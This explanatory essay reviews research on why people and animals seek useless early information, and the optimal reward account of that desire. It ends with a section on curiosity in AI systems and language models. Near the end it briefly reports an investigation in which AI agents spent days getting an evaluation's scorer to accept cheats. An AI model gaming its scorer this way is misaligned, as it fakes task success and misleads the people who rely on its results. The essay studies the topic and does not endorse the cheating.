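*Comparing Anticipation and Uncertainty-Penalty Accounts of Noninstrumental Information Seeking* (2022) compares three mathematical models across three experiments. As the wait got longer, people's interest in early news stayed the same or increased, and it depended very little on whether the outcomes were good or bad. The model based on a dislike of uncertainty predicted these results best.

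Liew and Newell (2021), in *Invariant information preferences across reward valence and magnitude*, report that people's interest in information also stayed much the same when the rewards were larger, which is harder for either view to explain. If a win-or-nothing prize doubles, the standard deviation of the payoff doubles too, so someone who dislikes that kind of uncertainty should want the news more. Entropy wouldn't change, but it predicted choices poorly in the coin and juice task. Liew and Newell also worked on the experiments with chocolate and noise, so these findings are not fully independent.

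### Expected reward and risk in the coin and juice task

Boosted anticipation predicts that people should value information more when the average reward is higher, because they have more to look forward to. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found little sign of this in their 2024 experiment. A higher expected reward clearly increased the value of information for only 4% of people, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. Greater uncertainty clearly increased it for 12%.

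People who disliked risk also paid more for news about uncertain outcomes. This counts against using one convex curve for both cues and rewards, but it doesn't rule out a convex curve that applies only to cues. With the squared curve, information is worth exactly the variance of the reward, whatever the average. Information is therefore worth more for the 50/50 offers than for the 25/50/25 offers, which matches how people and monkeys valued it. The experiment had no losses, which could have helped distinguish this theory from a dislike of uncertainty. But if the curve were also convex for losses, it would predict that people want bad news, and the two explanations would still be hard to tell apart.

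### Why the experiments disagree

A dislike of uncertainty and an attraction to good news together fit these results better than either motive alone. A dislike of uncertainty can't explain why people pay to stay ignorant, or why a monkey uncovers a cue when it already knows juice is coming. An attraction to good news can't easily explain why people become more curious about losses when those losses are more uncertain. Uncertainty has the more consistent effect, while the effect of good news is strong in some experiments and too small to detect in others.

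*Individual differences in information-seeking* (Kelly and Sharot, 2021) also found more than one motive. Across five studies, people considered how information would make them feel, whether it would be useful and whether it was about something they often thought about. The effect of L-DOPA on people's interest in gains and losses is another hint that the motives are separate.

The motives may also work together in a single process. *To know or not to know?* describes theories in which good-news cues become rewarding partly because they reduce uncertainty. Brain recordings haven't settled the question, since the responses reported in *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* fit both a reward for information and boosted anticipation.

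Some of the disagreement probably comes from how bad the news can be. Losing ten cents is not worth dreading, but a positive test for Huntington's disease can ruin the years before the illness begins. People can also avoid news for longer outside the laboratory: those who chose not to find out about the noise could avoid the news for at most 80 seconds, while someone at risk of Huntington's may be able to avoid it for decades.

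Experimenters also mean different things by bad news. When people are equally likely to lose 100 points or nothing, half the news is better than they expected, so someone who likes good news could choose to find out in the hope of getting some. A 90% chance of a loss is a better test, because the news will usually be bad.

### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would vary the average outcome and the uncertainty separately, for both gains and losses. It could use an outcome that people experience as soon as it arrives, such as a pleasant drink or painful heat, and let them pay to know early or to stay ignorant. A final cue before every outcome would give everyone the same chance to prepare.

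Suppose the outcomes are in the same proportions as the amounts of money in the earlier example. If boosted anticipation is people's only motive, they should pay about three times as much for early news about the 50-or-70 gain as about the 10-or-30 gain, and they should pay to avoid early news about the matching losses. If they only dislike uncertainty, they should pay the same amount for early news in all four cases. If they have both motives, they should pay less for news about losses than about gains, but they should still be more willing to pay for either when the possible outcomes are further apart.

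Van Lieshout and colleagues came close to this design, but they did not ask people to pay and gave them little to look forward to. The coin and juice task measured what people would pay, but only for news about gains. The hardest part would be finding a loss that people dread enough to avoid hearing about. Researchers can't ethically give participants anything as bad as a fatal illness, so they might have to combine laboratory experiments with studies of people already deciding whether to take a medical test.

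## Does the evidence fit the optimal reward account

If information is a built-in reward, we still have to explain why that reward evolved, whether animals dislike uncertainty, enjoy good news or both. According to the optimal reward account, it evolved because it helped limited learners leave more offspring. Nobody can check that directly, but we can check its consequences. Animals shouldn't have to learn from food that information is worth having. Informative cues should help a limited learner even when they can't change the outcome at hand. A search for the best internal reward should find something like the preference animals show in the laboratory. And animals with fewer limits should want useless information less.

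### Whether the desire is built in

If the desire is built in, it must be a desire for information in general, since monkeys are not born wanting to see a target of a particular colour, such as orange. Singh and colleagues point out that anything that predicts a built-in reward can become rewarding through ordinary learning. A monkey could therefore learn which colour leads to information without having to learn that information is good. This fits the 2009 experiment, in which the monkeys changed their choices when the experimenters swapped the colours.

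The monkeys may instead have learned to value information before the experiment began. A laboratory monkey has spent years learning from signs of what is coming, and those signs are useful. For example, the sound of a food trolley gives it time to get to the front of the cage. It may have learned that such signs are generally worth having, and so sought them in the experiment too.

A learned habit should fade once the cues stop being useful. If each useless cue removed 1% of the habit's strength, less than 1% would remain after 500 trials, which is only a few sessions for these monkeys. But their preference grew with training, as it did in rats. In the first learning experiment by Embrey and colleagues, the extra appeal of early news showed no clear sign of wearing off over 60 trials. People's choices of the worse-paying option declined at about the same rate whether or not it came with early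 news.

This is evidence against a general habit the animals brought with them, but not against ordinary conditioning, because water still followed the good-news cue every time.

Children might offer a better test, since they have had less time to learn. Singh and colleagues rely partly on the fact that babies explore soon after birth, but a baby handling a new object isn't seeking early news of a reward. *Multifaceted information-seeking motives in children* (Molinaro, Cogliati Dezza and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing this in two experiments with 400 children aged 4 to 12. The children saw two ponds containing fish, old cans and seaweed that could hide either. Each pond had a fisherman who had already hooked something, and the child could inspect one pond to narrow down what it was. Then either the child or the fisherman decided whether to reel it in. The fisherman couldn't see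 into the pond, so inspecting it was useful only if the child might get to decide.

Four-year-olds preferred to inspect ponds with a better likely catch, and ponds where they were more likely to make the decision. Children did not clearly prefer ponds with more seaweed, and so more uncertainty, until about age five. In a separate experiment, even four-year-olds were less confident about what was on the hook when there was more seaweed, so the younger children had probably noticed the uncertainty.

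This result doesn't settle the matter. Built-in traits can appear late, as adult teeth do, and Molinaro and colleagues note that younger children do respond to uncertainty in simpler tasks where it doesn't compete with other motives. On the other hand, a five-year-old has had five years in which finding things out was often useful, and could have learned to value information that way.

A more direct test would be to raise mice or chicks without any cues that food is coming, then offer them informative and uninformative cues. If they learned what the cues meant as quickly as other animals but showed no preference between them, the desire for information would seem to depend on experience.

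### Whether useless cues help a learner

*What's in the Box?* (2023), on how preschool children explore, gives the example of a hidden die roll. You can look at the die to see which number came up, but if you already know how it is weighted, you learn nothing that will help you later. A well-trained monkey is in the same position, because it already knows the odds and learns from the cue only how this trial turned out. Informative cues can help animals learn only when something about the world is still unknown to them.

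Suppose an animal tries a new action that brings food three steps later, and that without a cue the wait looks the same whatever the animal did. If the animal learns by TD(λ) with a learning rate of 0.1 and a λ of 0.5, each step back halves the correction. When a familiar good-news cue appears right after the action and causes a prediction error of 0.5, the action's value rises by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Without the cue, the same error comes with the food, and the value rises by 0.05 × 0.5³ = 0.00625. The cue makes the increase eight times as large, although the food comes at the same time either way.

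Informative cues can therefore help at least one kind of limited learner, but it is harder to show that they help real learners. Embrey and colleagues tested whether early news affected how well people learned what each option paid. In their first experiment, a win paid about 80 points on the option with early news and about 120 on the other. After the 60 choices, participants estimated the average win for each option. Their estimates were noisy, and the researchers excluded 19 of the 99 people for giving impossible answers. On average, those who remained knew which option paid more, and their estimates were similar to those of the group that never got early news.

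Early news didn't change how people reacted to wins and losses either. They stayed with an option after 69% of wins with early news and 68% without it, and switched after 38% of losses with early news and 40% without it.

A second experiment with 253 students varied which option paid more. Early news raised the odds of choosing an option by a factor of 1.46 when that option paid less and 1.32 when both paid the same. It made no difference (a factor of 1.01) when the informative option paid more, which surprised the researchers. This time they asked for estimates repeatedly, both during the last 15 choices and afterwards. People with early news slightly overrated the worse option in some comparisons but not others. Embrey and colleagues conclude that early news had no consistent effect on what people learned.

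This is useful evidence against the explanation that people choose early news because they come to believe it brings more reward. It is weaker evidence against the idea that informative cues help learning, because the cues in this experiment had little chance to help. A happy face meant a win but didn't show how many points it was worth, which was what people had to learn. People had already been told that the odds were 50%. They also did nothing else during the 20-second wait, so they were unlikely to be confused about which choice had earned the points. A fairer test would have people take several actions before each outcome and work out which ones mattered.

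Curiosity might also help learning by making answers easier to remember. Earlier studies found that people remembered answers better when they had been more curious about them. But *Curiosity in younger and older adults* (Hirsch, Fisher and Cyr, 2026) found that curiosity about trivia questions did not predict better recall. Satisfaction with the answer did, which suggests that recall depends on how satisfying people find the answer rather than how much they wanted it.

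### Whether a search would find the same reward

The published searches found several internal rewards that make up for an agent's limits, but none of them would produce the monkeys' behaviour. One was a reward for actions the agent had not taken recently. Sorg and colleagues set this reward at 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the action in the same situation. If we count in trials for simplicity, an option chosen on the last trial earns 1 − 1/1 = 0, while one last chosen ten trials ago earns 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. An agent with this reward would be drawn to whichever target it had been neglecting, whereas Monkey V chose the informative target nearly every time.

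The agent in the Dark Room also had a small reward for novelty, but that reward fades as the agent repeats an action. After 999 tries, the reward for trying the action again is 0.047 × 1/1,000, or 0.000047. The same agent got 0.267 for a meal, more than 5,000 times as much. The penalty for having a bad model of the world doesn't explain the preference either, since a trained monkey knows the odds for both targets.

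Animals do show something closer to a reward for learning when no food or water is involved. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, gave 11 adult Japanese macaques a touchscreen game with no reward. When a monkey pressed one of two buttons, a cartoon puppet popped up from behind a hedge, hid, and popped up again. One button made the puppet appear in nearly the same place every time, while the other made it appear somewhere around a spot that moved after every five presses. A second experiment paired this partly predictable puppet with one that could appear anywhere.

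The monkeys favored certain colors or sides from the start, so the researchers compared their choices with those they made in sessions where the buttons only rang a bell. In both experiments, the monkeys chose the partly predictable button more often with the puppets than with the bell alone.

| Alternative to the partly predictable puppet | Chose its button when no puppets appeared | Chose its button when puppets appeared |
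|---|---|---|
| Puppet that stayed in nearly the same place | 47.5% | 57.1% |
| Puppet that could appear anywhere | 46.4% | 59.9% |

The effect is small, and only eight monkeys in the first experiment and five in the second played enough to be included. The data from the puppet sessions alone can't rule out an even split between the buttons. The monkeys' speed is more convincing. When they pressed the same button twice in a row, they took about half as long to return to the partly predictable puppet as to the fixed one, and about a third as long as to the random one.

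Iki and colleagues suggest that such a preference keeps animals away from things that are too simple or too random to learn from. The preference for early news about drinks looks different, because monkeys want news more about a drink that is equally likely to be big or small than about one they can partly predict. The equal-odds drink is like the random puppet, since a monkey that knows the odds has nothing more to learn from it. Monkeys also keep wanting this news for weeks, whereas the macaques with the puppets got slower to press again as the sessions went on, which suggests they were losing interest.

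Monkeys may therefore want both to learn how something works and to know what they are about to get. The first desire is easier to explain as a reward for limited learners. But even the puppet result doesn't match the rewards the searches found. A reward for neglected actions would make a monkey switch buttons, whereas in the first experiment the monkeys tended to repeat their last choice. A penalty for predicting badly would steer them away from a puppet whose favourite spot kept moving.

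These mismatches don't count heavily against the account, because Singh, Sorg and their colleagues did not include a reward for early news in their searches. Their results show that evolution could have favored some kind of curiosity, but give little reason to expect a desire for early news in particular.

### Whether the desire weakens as limits relax

Testing whether people with better memories pay less for useless information would be a flawed test of the account. In the planning experiment by Sorg and colleagues, a different internal reward helped most at intermediate planning depths and not at all at either extreme. An animal that gets better at planning might therefore benefit more or less from such a reward, depending on how well it planned before.

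The other problem is that members of a species inherit much the same rewards from evolution. Someone with an unusually good memory would still inherit a reward that suited the average ancestor. Differences between people therefore test the account only if the reward adjusts to each person's limits.

The evidence on how individuals differ is thin. Ben-Artzi, Luria and Shahar (2022), in *Working memory capacity estimates moderate value learning for outcome-irrelevant features*, tested 174 people on a task where they could win money. Participants tended to value one response key over another even though the researchers had told them that the keys made no difference. People who could hold more in working memory did this less. If paying for useless information is a similar mistake, those people should also pay less for it, but a preference for a key may have nothing to do with curiosity.

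In *Real or bogus* (2018), a study of who falls for phishing emails, 55% of participants were willing to pay to learn which lottery had determined their payment. Those who would pay more did worse on a quiz about security. The optimal reward account would predict a relationship in this direction if the quiz measured general ability, but it may only have measured knowledge of security.

The evidence on age is also mixed. Older children remember more and plan further ahead than younger ones, so they should be better at judging when information is useful and have less need for a general dislike of uncertainty. In the fishing game, older children paid more attention to usefulness, but also to uncertainty. Among older adults, declining memory might lead to more reliance on a general liking for information. *Curiosity across the adult lifespan* (2025) describes nearly the opposite idea, that older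 people become choosier about what they engage with because thinking takes more effort. Hirsch and colleagues found no differences between younger and older adults in their trivia experiment.

Comparing species makes more sense, because evolution could have given each its own reward. Goldfish showed no preference for information. Starlings clearly preferred it when choosing it meant losing 80% of their food, and perhaps even at 90%. People and monkey R gave up about a sixth of their average reward in the coin and juice task. Mice fall between the starlings and the monkey. In *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking* (Bussell, Badman and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the 2026 mouse study, thirsty mice chose between two ports where water might arrive after ten seconds. Only one port had odours that indicated whether water was coming.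 The mice chose that port 68% of the time, and valued the information at more than half the water they could expect on an average trial.

These numbers resemble the curve from the planning experiment, with no preference in the simplest animal, a strong one in the middle and a weaker one in the best planners. But the resemblance is easy to see only after the fact. The experiments used different rewards and delays, and subjects had to give up different amounts for the information. Nobody has shown that starlings are less limited than goldfish but more limited than people in the way that matters here. Rats also gave up much less than starlings, and it isn't obvious which limit would explain the difference.

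### Whether the account can be refuted

A critic could say that no result could count against the account, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent with some set of limits. Suppose a rat always turns left in a maze, even when the food is on the right. We could imagine that its ancestors lived where predators usually came from the right, and that attacks were too rare for any one rat to learn from, so evolution made turning left rewarding. This story makes the rat's behaviour optimal given its limits, but we learn nothing about rats from it.

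The same can happen with information. If an animal gives up some of its reward for useless information, we can say that it can't judge what is useful. If it ignores the information, as goldfish did, we can say that looking for information did its ancestors more harm than good. If it gives up some of its reward to avoid the information, we can say that information distracts an animal with limited attention.

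The theory doesn't prevent this. Singh and colleagues call their formulation "very general" because they place minimal constraints on the agent, its possible rewards, its environment and what counts as success. In their box experiment, they chose a 10% chance that an open box would close at each step so that running between the two boxes would usually be better than waiting at one. An open box took ten steps to close on average, which was longer than the walk between boxes. Had the boxes closed much sooner, waiting would have been better, and the search might have found a different reward.

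The best reply is that researchers can measure an animal's limits before asking which reward would suit it. They could find out how many steps ahead a monkey plans in a maze, or how long a drink can be delayed before the monkey stops connecting it with the action that earned it. Sorg and colleagues worked in this order. They fixed an agent's planning depth at each value from zero to nine, searched for the best reward at each depth, and counted the worms the agent ate. If researchers did the same with a monkey's measured limits and the best reward gave no value to early news, that version of the account would fail.

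This answers only part of the objection. We can measure a monkey's memory, but not how often its ancestors could use what they found out. Researchers also have to decide which rewards evolution could have produced. For now, the optimal reward account is better seen as a way of building explanations than as an explanation that has passed a test. The foraging view has made predictions that could more easily be proved wrong. One was that animals would ignore the time after bad news, which was right for pigeons and apparently wrong for rats.

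### Where the foraging view agrees and differs

The foraging and optimal reward accounts both hold that paying for useless information is a mistake only in the laboratory, and that it comes from something that worked in the wild. Both can also accept that good-news cues become rewarding through conditioning. The foraging rule could be a special case of the optimal reward account, because an animal that ignores the time after bad news is learning to maximise something other than its real rate of food.

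The two views differ on how the information was once useful. The foraging view is that it saved the animal time on the prey it was chasing, and the limited-learner view is that it could also improve decisions the animal made much later. The table shows where their predictions differ.

| Situation | Foraging rule | Reward for limited learners | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| News comes just before the food | No interest | Little interest | Starlings almost never chose it |
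| The wait after bad news gets much longer | Preference stays | Preference weakens, unless animals ignore the wait | Pigeons still preferred the informative option |
| The outcome is already over | No interest | Interest, if it could help next time | People often looked |
| The event has nothing to do with food | No interest | Interest, if there is something to learn | Macaques slightly preferred the partly predictable puppet |

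The last two rows favor the limited-learner view, though other explanations are possible. In *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions*, people who had turned over the worst possible card still chose 49% of the time to see what the other deck would have given them, even though they had nothing left to abandon. But their interest dropped sharply when looking had even a small cost, and the researchers suggest that people may have looked to manage their regret.

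The mouse experiment is harder to assign to one view. Mice left the port after nearly every odour that meant no water, just as the foraging view assumes animals would in the wild. Bussell and colleagues found no strong link between how often a mouse left and how strongly it preferred information, which they take as a sign that the mice mainly wanted the information itself. But if nearly all the mice left nearly every time, they varied too little for a link to be easy to detect. The mice also stopped caring about information when the wait was only one to four seconds. Both views can explain this, because leaving saves little time when the wait is short, and a short wait makes it easier to connect the water with the choice that led to it.

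### What a simulation would have to show

A simulation could separate the two views by evolving agents in worlds where information has different uses. The agents would learn from prediction errors, with memory and learning rates matched to measurements from real animals. They would move between patches where food arrives some time after they act, and could give up a little reward to see a cue that shows early whether food is coming.

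The researchers would then create four kinds of world by varying whether agents could leave as soon as they saw a bad cue or had to wait, and whether the same action always worked or each new patch rewarded a different one, so that the agents always had something to learn. For each kind of world, they would search for the internal reward that led to the most food over a whole life. The possible rewards should include a bonus for removing uncertainty about food, a bonus for good news only, and the rewards for neglected actions and novelty from the earlier searches. The search should also allow negative values for any of these.

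Finally, the researchers would put the winning agents, with their rewards unchanged, into the monkeys' task, where the cues are useless and nothing is left to learn. If only agents from worlds where they could leave paid for early news, that would support the foraging view. If agents from worlds where they always had to wait but had something to learn also paid, learning alone would have been enough to make information worth wanting. If agents paid even when they came from worlds where they could neither leave nor learn anything, the simulation would probably be flawed.

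Repeating the search with different limits would test the rest of the account. The bonus should stop helping once an agent can work out what each piece of information is worth. The agents should also give up more for information when the possible amounts of food vary more, as people and monkeys did, even though nobody designed the search to produce this.

Even a clear result would show only that evolution could have produced the desire in this way. The result would be more convincing if the simulation also predicted something nobody had yet measured, such as how much water a monkey would give up for early news after researchers had tested its memory.

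## Could training give AI systems a motive to know for its own sake

An AI system could come to seek information for its own sake in at least three ways. Its designers could reward it for curiosity. Training could produce the tendency unintentionally, if gathering information usually improved its score. Or the system could pick up the habit from human writing, which is full of people wanting to know how things turned out.

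Nobody can yet reliably tell what an AI system wants from its internal workings, so the evidence has to come mainly from its choices. The monkeys' behavior is a reasonable standard. They kept choosing early news after long training, when they knew the odds and had nothing left to learn, and some gave up water for it. An AI system would meet this standard if it regularly gave up part of its score for information while correctly reporting that it had no use for that information.

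### How training differs from evolution

On the optimal reward account, evolution selected among internal rewards, and each animal then learned how to act from the ones it inherited. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are usually trained more directly. Engineers first train the model to predict text. Then, in post-training, they give it tasks, score its attempts and adjust the numbers inside it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This process doesn't require the model to contain a reward of its own, and the scoring usually stops when training ends.

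Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, say that a reward captures what an agent should strive for, while a policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions, captures how to act. A new policy changes behaviour at once, while a new reward works slowly because the agent has to learn from it. But a reward can remain useful after changes that would make a policy fail. Suppose someone swaps an agent's left and right controls. An agent with a fixed habit of pressing "left" at the first corner will go the wrong way. An agent rewarded for reaching new places will be clumsy for a while and then find new places again.

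By this reasoning, post-training should tend to produce habits of looking things up in particular situations rather than a general desire to know. The monkeys showed something more general when they kept choosing the information after it was moved to a new colour. But a large language model can adjust to new rules just by reading them, so it can be hard to tell a good enough policy from a desire.

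Training and evolution both keep whatever does well on average, so a tendency that usually helps can persist in cases where it is useless. Samuelson and Swinkels argued that evolution gives animals desires because mutations can't easily give them knowledge. But post-training can teach a model when information is useful, as long as the training tasks include cases where it isn't.

### When designers reward curiosity

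Many standard learning algorithms choose actions as if they would never learn anything more. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there or spend energy visiting a neighbouring bush, which has a one in ten chance of being the better food source. A good learner accounts for being able to return if the bush is empty. An algorithm that ignores future learning calculates the value of the visit as if the caterpillar would stay on the bush even if it were empty, so it undervalues the visit. An extra reward for finding things out can correct this, which is one reason designers add curiosity rewards.

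The extra reward can also come to dominate the agent's behavior. A common version rewards the agent whenever its predictions are wrong, on the theory that surprises show where there is something to learn. An agent with this reward can get stuck in front of a television that changes channels at random, because it never learns to predict the next picture. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

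Lidayan and colleagues reproduced it in a row of eight squares, numbered 0 to 7. The agent starts each eight-step episode on square 0, and the only real reward is on square 7. It can move left, move right or watch TV. Watching does nothing except on squares 1 and 2, where it puts the agent on one of those two squares at random. The curiosity reward is:

curiosity reward = (η / 2) × distance between the predicted square and the actual one

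Here η sets the strength of the curiosity reward. The agent predicts every other move correctly after seeing it once, but its prediction for the TV is off by one square half the time. Watching therefore yields an average of η/4 per step, no matter how long the agent watches. With an η of 4, an agent that steps to square 1 and watches for the other seven steps collects about 7 points of curiosity reward per episode. When η was 4 or higher, the agent reliably learned to watch TV and earned almost none of the real reward.

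The remedy splits curiosity into two rewards. The agent receives the first for being somewhere unfamiliar, but it is subtracted when the agent leaves. Each square has a fixed unfamiliarity score: 0 for the starting square, 1 for squares 1 to 3, and 3 for squares 4 to 7. The reward for a step is 0.95 times the score of the new square, minus the score of the old one.

| Step | Reward for unfamiliarity |
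|---|---|
| From square 0 to square 1 | 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95 |
| Watching TV on square 1 or 2 | 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05 |
| From square 3 to square 4 | 0.95 × 3 − 1 = 1.85 |
| Back from square 4 to square 3 | 0.95 × 1 − 3 = −2.05 |

Watching TV now slightly reduces the agent's total reward, and walking back and forth adds nothing overall. The second reward is for improving the agent's predictions, measured by the best accuracy it has reached so far on a fixed set of moves. That best score never falls and has an upper limit, so the agent can't keep getting this reward forever. With both rewards, the agent found square 7 sooner than it did with no curiosity reward, and it kept collecting the real reward there. Lidayan and colleagues prove more generally that once a quantity that never falls has nearly stopped rising, rewarding it can't make a bad plan look much better than a good one.

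Neither the original curiosity reward nor the repaired one would make an agent choose like the monkeys. In the monkeys' first task, the shape of the cue was a surprise with either option, but the drink was a second surprise only after a meaningless cue. An agent rewarded for surprise would therefore choose the meaningless cue. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions would be indifferent, because after long training it would have nothing left to improve.

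A penalty for surprise, which is nearly the opposite of a curiosity reward, fits the monkeys' behavior. Some designers use such a penalty, for example to keep a driverless car away from erratic drivers, though Lidayan and colleagues note that it can leave an agent staring at a wall. In the monkeys' task, it would favor the informative option, which brings one surprise instead of two. Designers could build an agent that gives up reward for information it cannot use, either with this penalty or by rewarding early information directly, but the usual curiosity rewards would not produce one.

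### Letting a search design the reward

Two projects from around 2020 had a computer search for curiosity rewards, much as the optimal reward problem describes. In *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) started from the hypothesis that curiosity evolved because it makes animals explore early in life. Their search covered tens of thousands of short programs, each with at most seven building blocks. Each program turned an agent's experience into a reward, and an ordinary learning algorithm then learned from that reward. To save computing time, the researchers first tried the programs in environments that needed little computation, then tried only the promising ones in environments that needed more.

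The two best programs were new, as far as the researchers knew. They matched or outperformed published curiosity rewards designed by humans, on tasks as different as navigating a grid and controlling a simulated hopping robot.

Zheng and colleagues used a more efficient method. Their reward was a neural network with a memory of everything the agent had done in its life. They calculated how a small change to the reward would affect what the agent learned, and therefore its total score over its lifetime, then changed the reward in the direction that raised that score. In one of their worlds, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 attempts but moved when a new agent began its life. A good reward in that world sends the agent to places it hasn't visited until it finds the goal, then makes it return there. They report that a reward for seeking information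 can emerge in this way if it is useful.

This supports the optimal reward account better than the experiment with boxes did, because nobody specified which features of the world might be worth rewarding. But finding the goal helped the agent on all its later attempts. Neither project tested whether its agents would give something up for information they couldn't use.

Researchers have since given language models curiosity rewards too. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) objects that some of these rewards measure the wrong thing. One method adds a bonus for answers with high perplexity, meaning answers to whose wording the model assigns a low probability. A model could earn that bonus by phrasing its answers oddly, without learning anything about the world.

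One proposed definition counts an agent as curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions, chooses actions that should improve them further, and remembers what it learns. Its proponents think current language-model agents mostly try varied guesses instead. The definition is useful for building research assistants, but it excludes the trained monkeys, because their choices didn't improve their predictions of later drinks.

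### Looking things up when it doesn't pay

A language model that can search the web or consult someone has to decide whether to look for information, where to look and when to stop. *From Search to Decision* (2026) treats these decisions as abilities that post-training can shape. If looking nearly always helped during post-training, a model might keep looking when it doesn't help.

Some language models ask for help surprisingly often, even when doing so guarantees a lower score. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. The model could answer by itself or hand the question to an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point either way, but the model lost points for consulting the expert. At the highest penalty, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored −0.5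 at best, while a wrong answer of its own would have scored 0. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of these trials, depending on the model.

The details suggest that this comes from poor arithmetic, though it resembles the monkeys giving up water. The models could nearly always identify the larger of two numbers. But when a purely numerical task gave them the chances of success and the costs, they picked the action with the higher expected score only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. When the researchers supplied both expected scores, this rose to between 83.4% and 99.7%.

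The quality of the information also had little effect on how often the models asked for it. When consulting was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% changed the rate of asking by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points. A model that maximised its score would have asked at least 42 points more often, and a model with a motive to know the answer should also have preferred the better expert. In four of the seven models, adding a small cost made asking more common. The models did ask more often when they were less confident, which would fit a dislike of uncertainty, but asking for help when unsure is also a sensible rule for getting answers right.

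*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) cites a closer parallel to the animal experiments. *Not all information is worth asking for*, by Lee and colleagues, found that language models pay for checks that can't change their decision. But this could be a reasoning error, if the models don't work out that the checks are useless.

Zhang's own experiment helps with this question because it made looking at information harmful. An agent could read some records and then travel back in time once to change an event. Under one rule, whatever the agent had read stayed true. In one story, a dance can take place only if a dragon head was on the troupe's van, and the agent can go back and load it. If the agent first looks at a photo of the storage room, the photo has a 70% chance of showing the head still there, in which case nobody can load it. Looking at the photo therefore cuts the chance of success from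 100% to 30%.

Each model went through each of 30 stories with a record like this 12 times. The table shows how often three of the models read the record.

| Model | Reading was harmless | Reading could block the change | Reading could block the change, with a reminder on every record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 1% |

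The reminder was only a general warning that reading a record can make some changes impossible. It appeared under every record, so it didn't reveal which one to avoid. With the reminder, the models rarely read the harmful record but still read the ones they needed. This suggests that they had been treating reading as harmless and could work out the harm once something made them consider it. A strong desire to know would have been harder to suppress with one sentence. However, a weak desire could have been outweighed and gone unnoticed, because reading the harmful record lowered the chance of success by at least 22.5 percentage points in every story.

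Two other models behaved differently. DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record only 4% of the time even without a reminder. The older GPT-4o-mini read it 72% of the time, and no reminder helped.

Agents can also show too little interest in what they find. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, hid complete solutions in the places where agents were working. In one set of tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation in 97.54% of attempts for a command that would show it the full solution, but used the command in 0.53% of attempts. In another set, it used the solution in 11% of runs when it reasoned briefly and 37% when it reasoned at length. Some agents may have left the solutions alone because using them looked like cheating, but a general drive to find things out should have led more of them to look.

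A model trained on the narrower set of tasks looked at solutions to such tasks in 3.7% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for a model trained on a broader set. Post-training can therefore make a model more or less likely to look at unexpected information, depending on the tasks.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to want to learn how it was scored. Few facts are more useful to someone taking a test, so this interest need not be curiosity. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that agents worked for days on getting the scorer to accept cheats. They therefore probably wanted the knowledge to score better. Their interest would look more like a motive to know for its own sake if they kept investigating after their scores were final,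 or worked as hard to understand a scorer that would never grade them.

### Questions learned from people

Language models learn from text that includes people's questions, so a model can ask a curious-sounding question without any reward for curiosity. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, compared questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions that models wrote when told to speak as someone from each country. The models' questions were more open-ended, less ambiguous and closer to those of people in Western countries. Further training on human questions, with only about 1,000 examples per country, narrowed the gap between one of the models and people by up to half.

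In ordinary conversations, models seldom ask such questions. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) sorted the questions in four collections of chats. A question counted as curious if it looked for reasons, assumptions or alternatives, as in "What else might explain this?", but not if it only kept the task moving, as in "What format should I use?" Between 17% and 28% of the questions were curious, although people had written the assistant's side in one of the four collections. The researchers say they measured behaviour, not an inner state.

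Asking questions doesn't show that a system values information for its own sake. A model may ask "What assumptions are you making?" to make the user think, without having any use for the answer or interest in it. Users may also like such questions, so post-training could favor them as it favors politeness. A model that wants information only to do its task well will also ask plenty of questions.

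Models also differ in what they rate as worth knowing. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) asked 11 models whether each of 142 short arguments was worth pursuing for each of 71 purposes. Most correlations between pairs of models were between 0.20 and 0.60, and one small model's correlations with the others were even lower. For example, one argument was that a system with many parties makes it harder to pass laws. Several models rated it as almost certainly worth pursuing for someone who wants to oppose collectivism, while others rated it close to zero.

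We would expect more agreement if models simply absorbed a shared human sense of what is interesting. But the researchers gave the models a purpose every time, so the ratings are judgements of usefulness, and we can't infer from them what a model would look into without a purpose.

### Whether more capable agents would keep the drive

There is a good argument that better agents won't need a separate drive to know. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent would gain nothing from one, and real systems can already estimate what some information is worth. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language models estimated the instrumental value of a possible question, subtracted a penalty for bothering the user, and asked only if the result was positive. Without tuning, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. An agent that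 follows it will never ask for information that can't change its decision, provided its estimates are right.

The counterargument is that training removes an unnecessary habit only if the habit lowers the score by enough to notice. Suppose a useless search lowers the score on a task by 0.01, while scores vary by about 0.5 from task to task for other reasons. It would take about 5,000 tasks with the search and 5,000 without it just for the difference in average scores to be as large as its standard error. If training doesn't penalize searches, useless ones don't lower the score, so there is no pressure to drop them. A capable agent might then know that a search is pointless and still do it, as people do when they check the result of a match for the third time.

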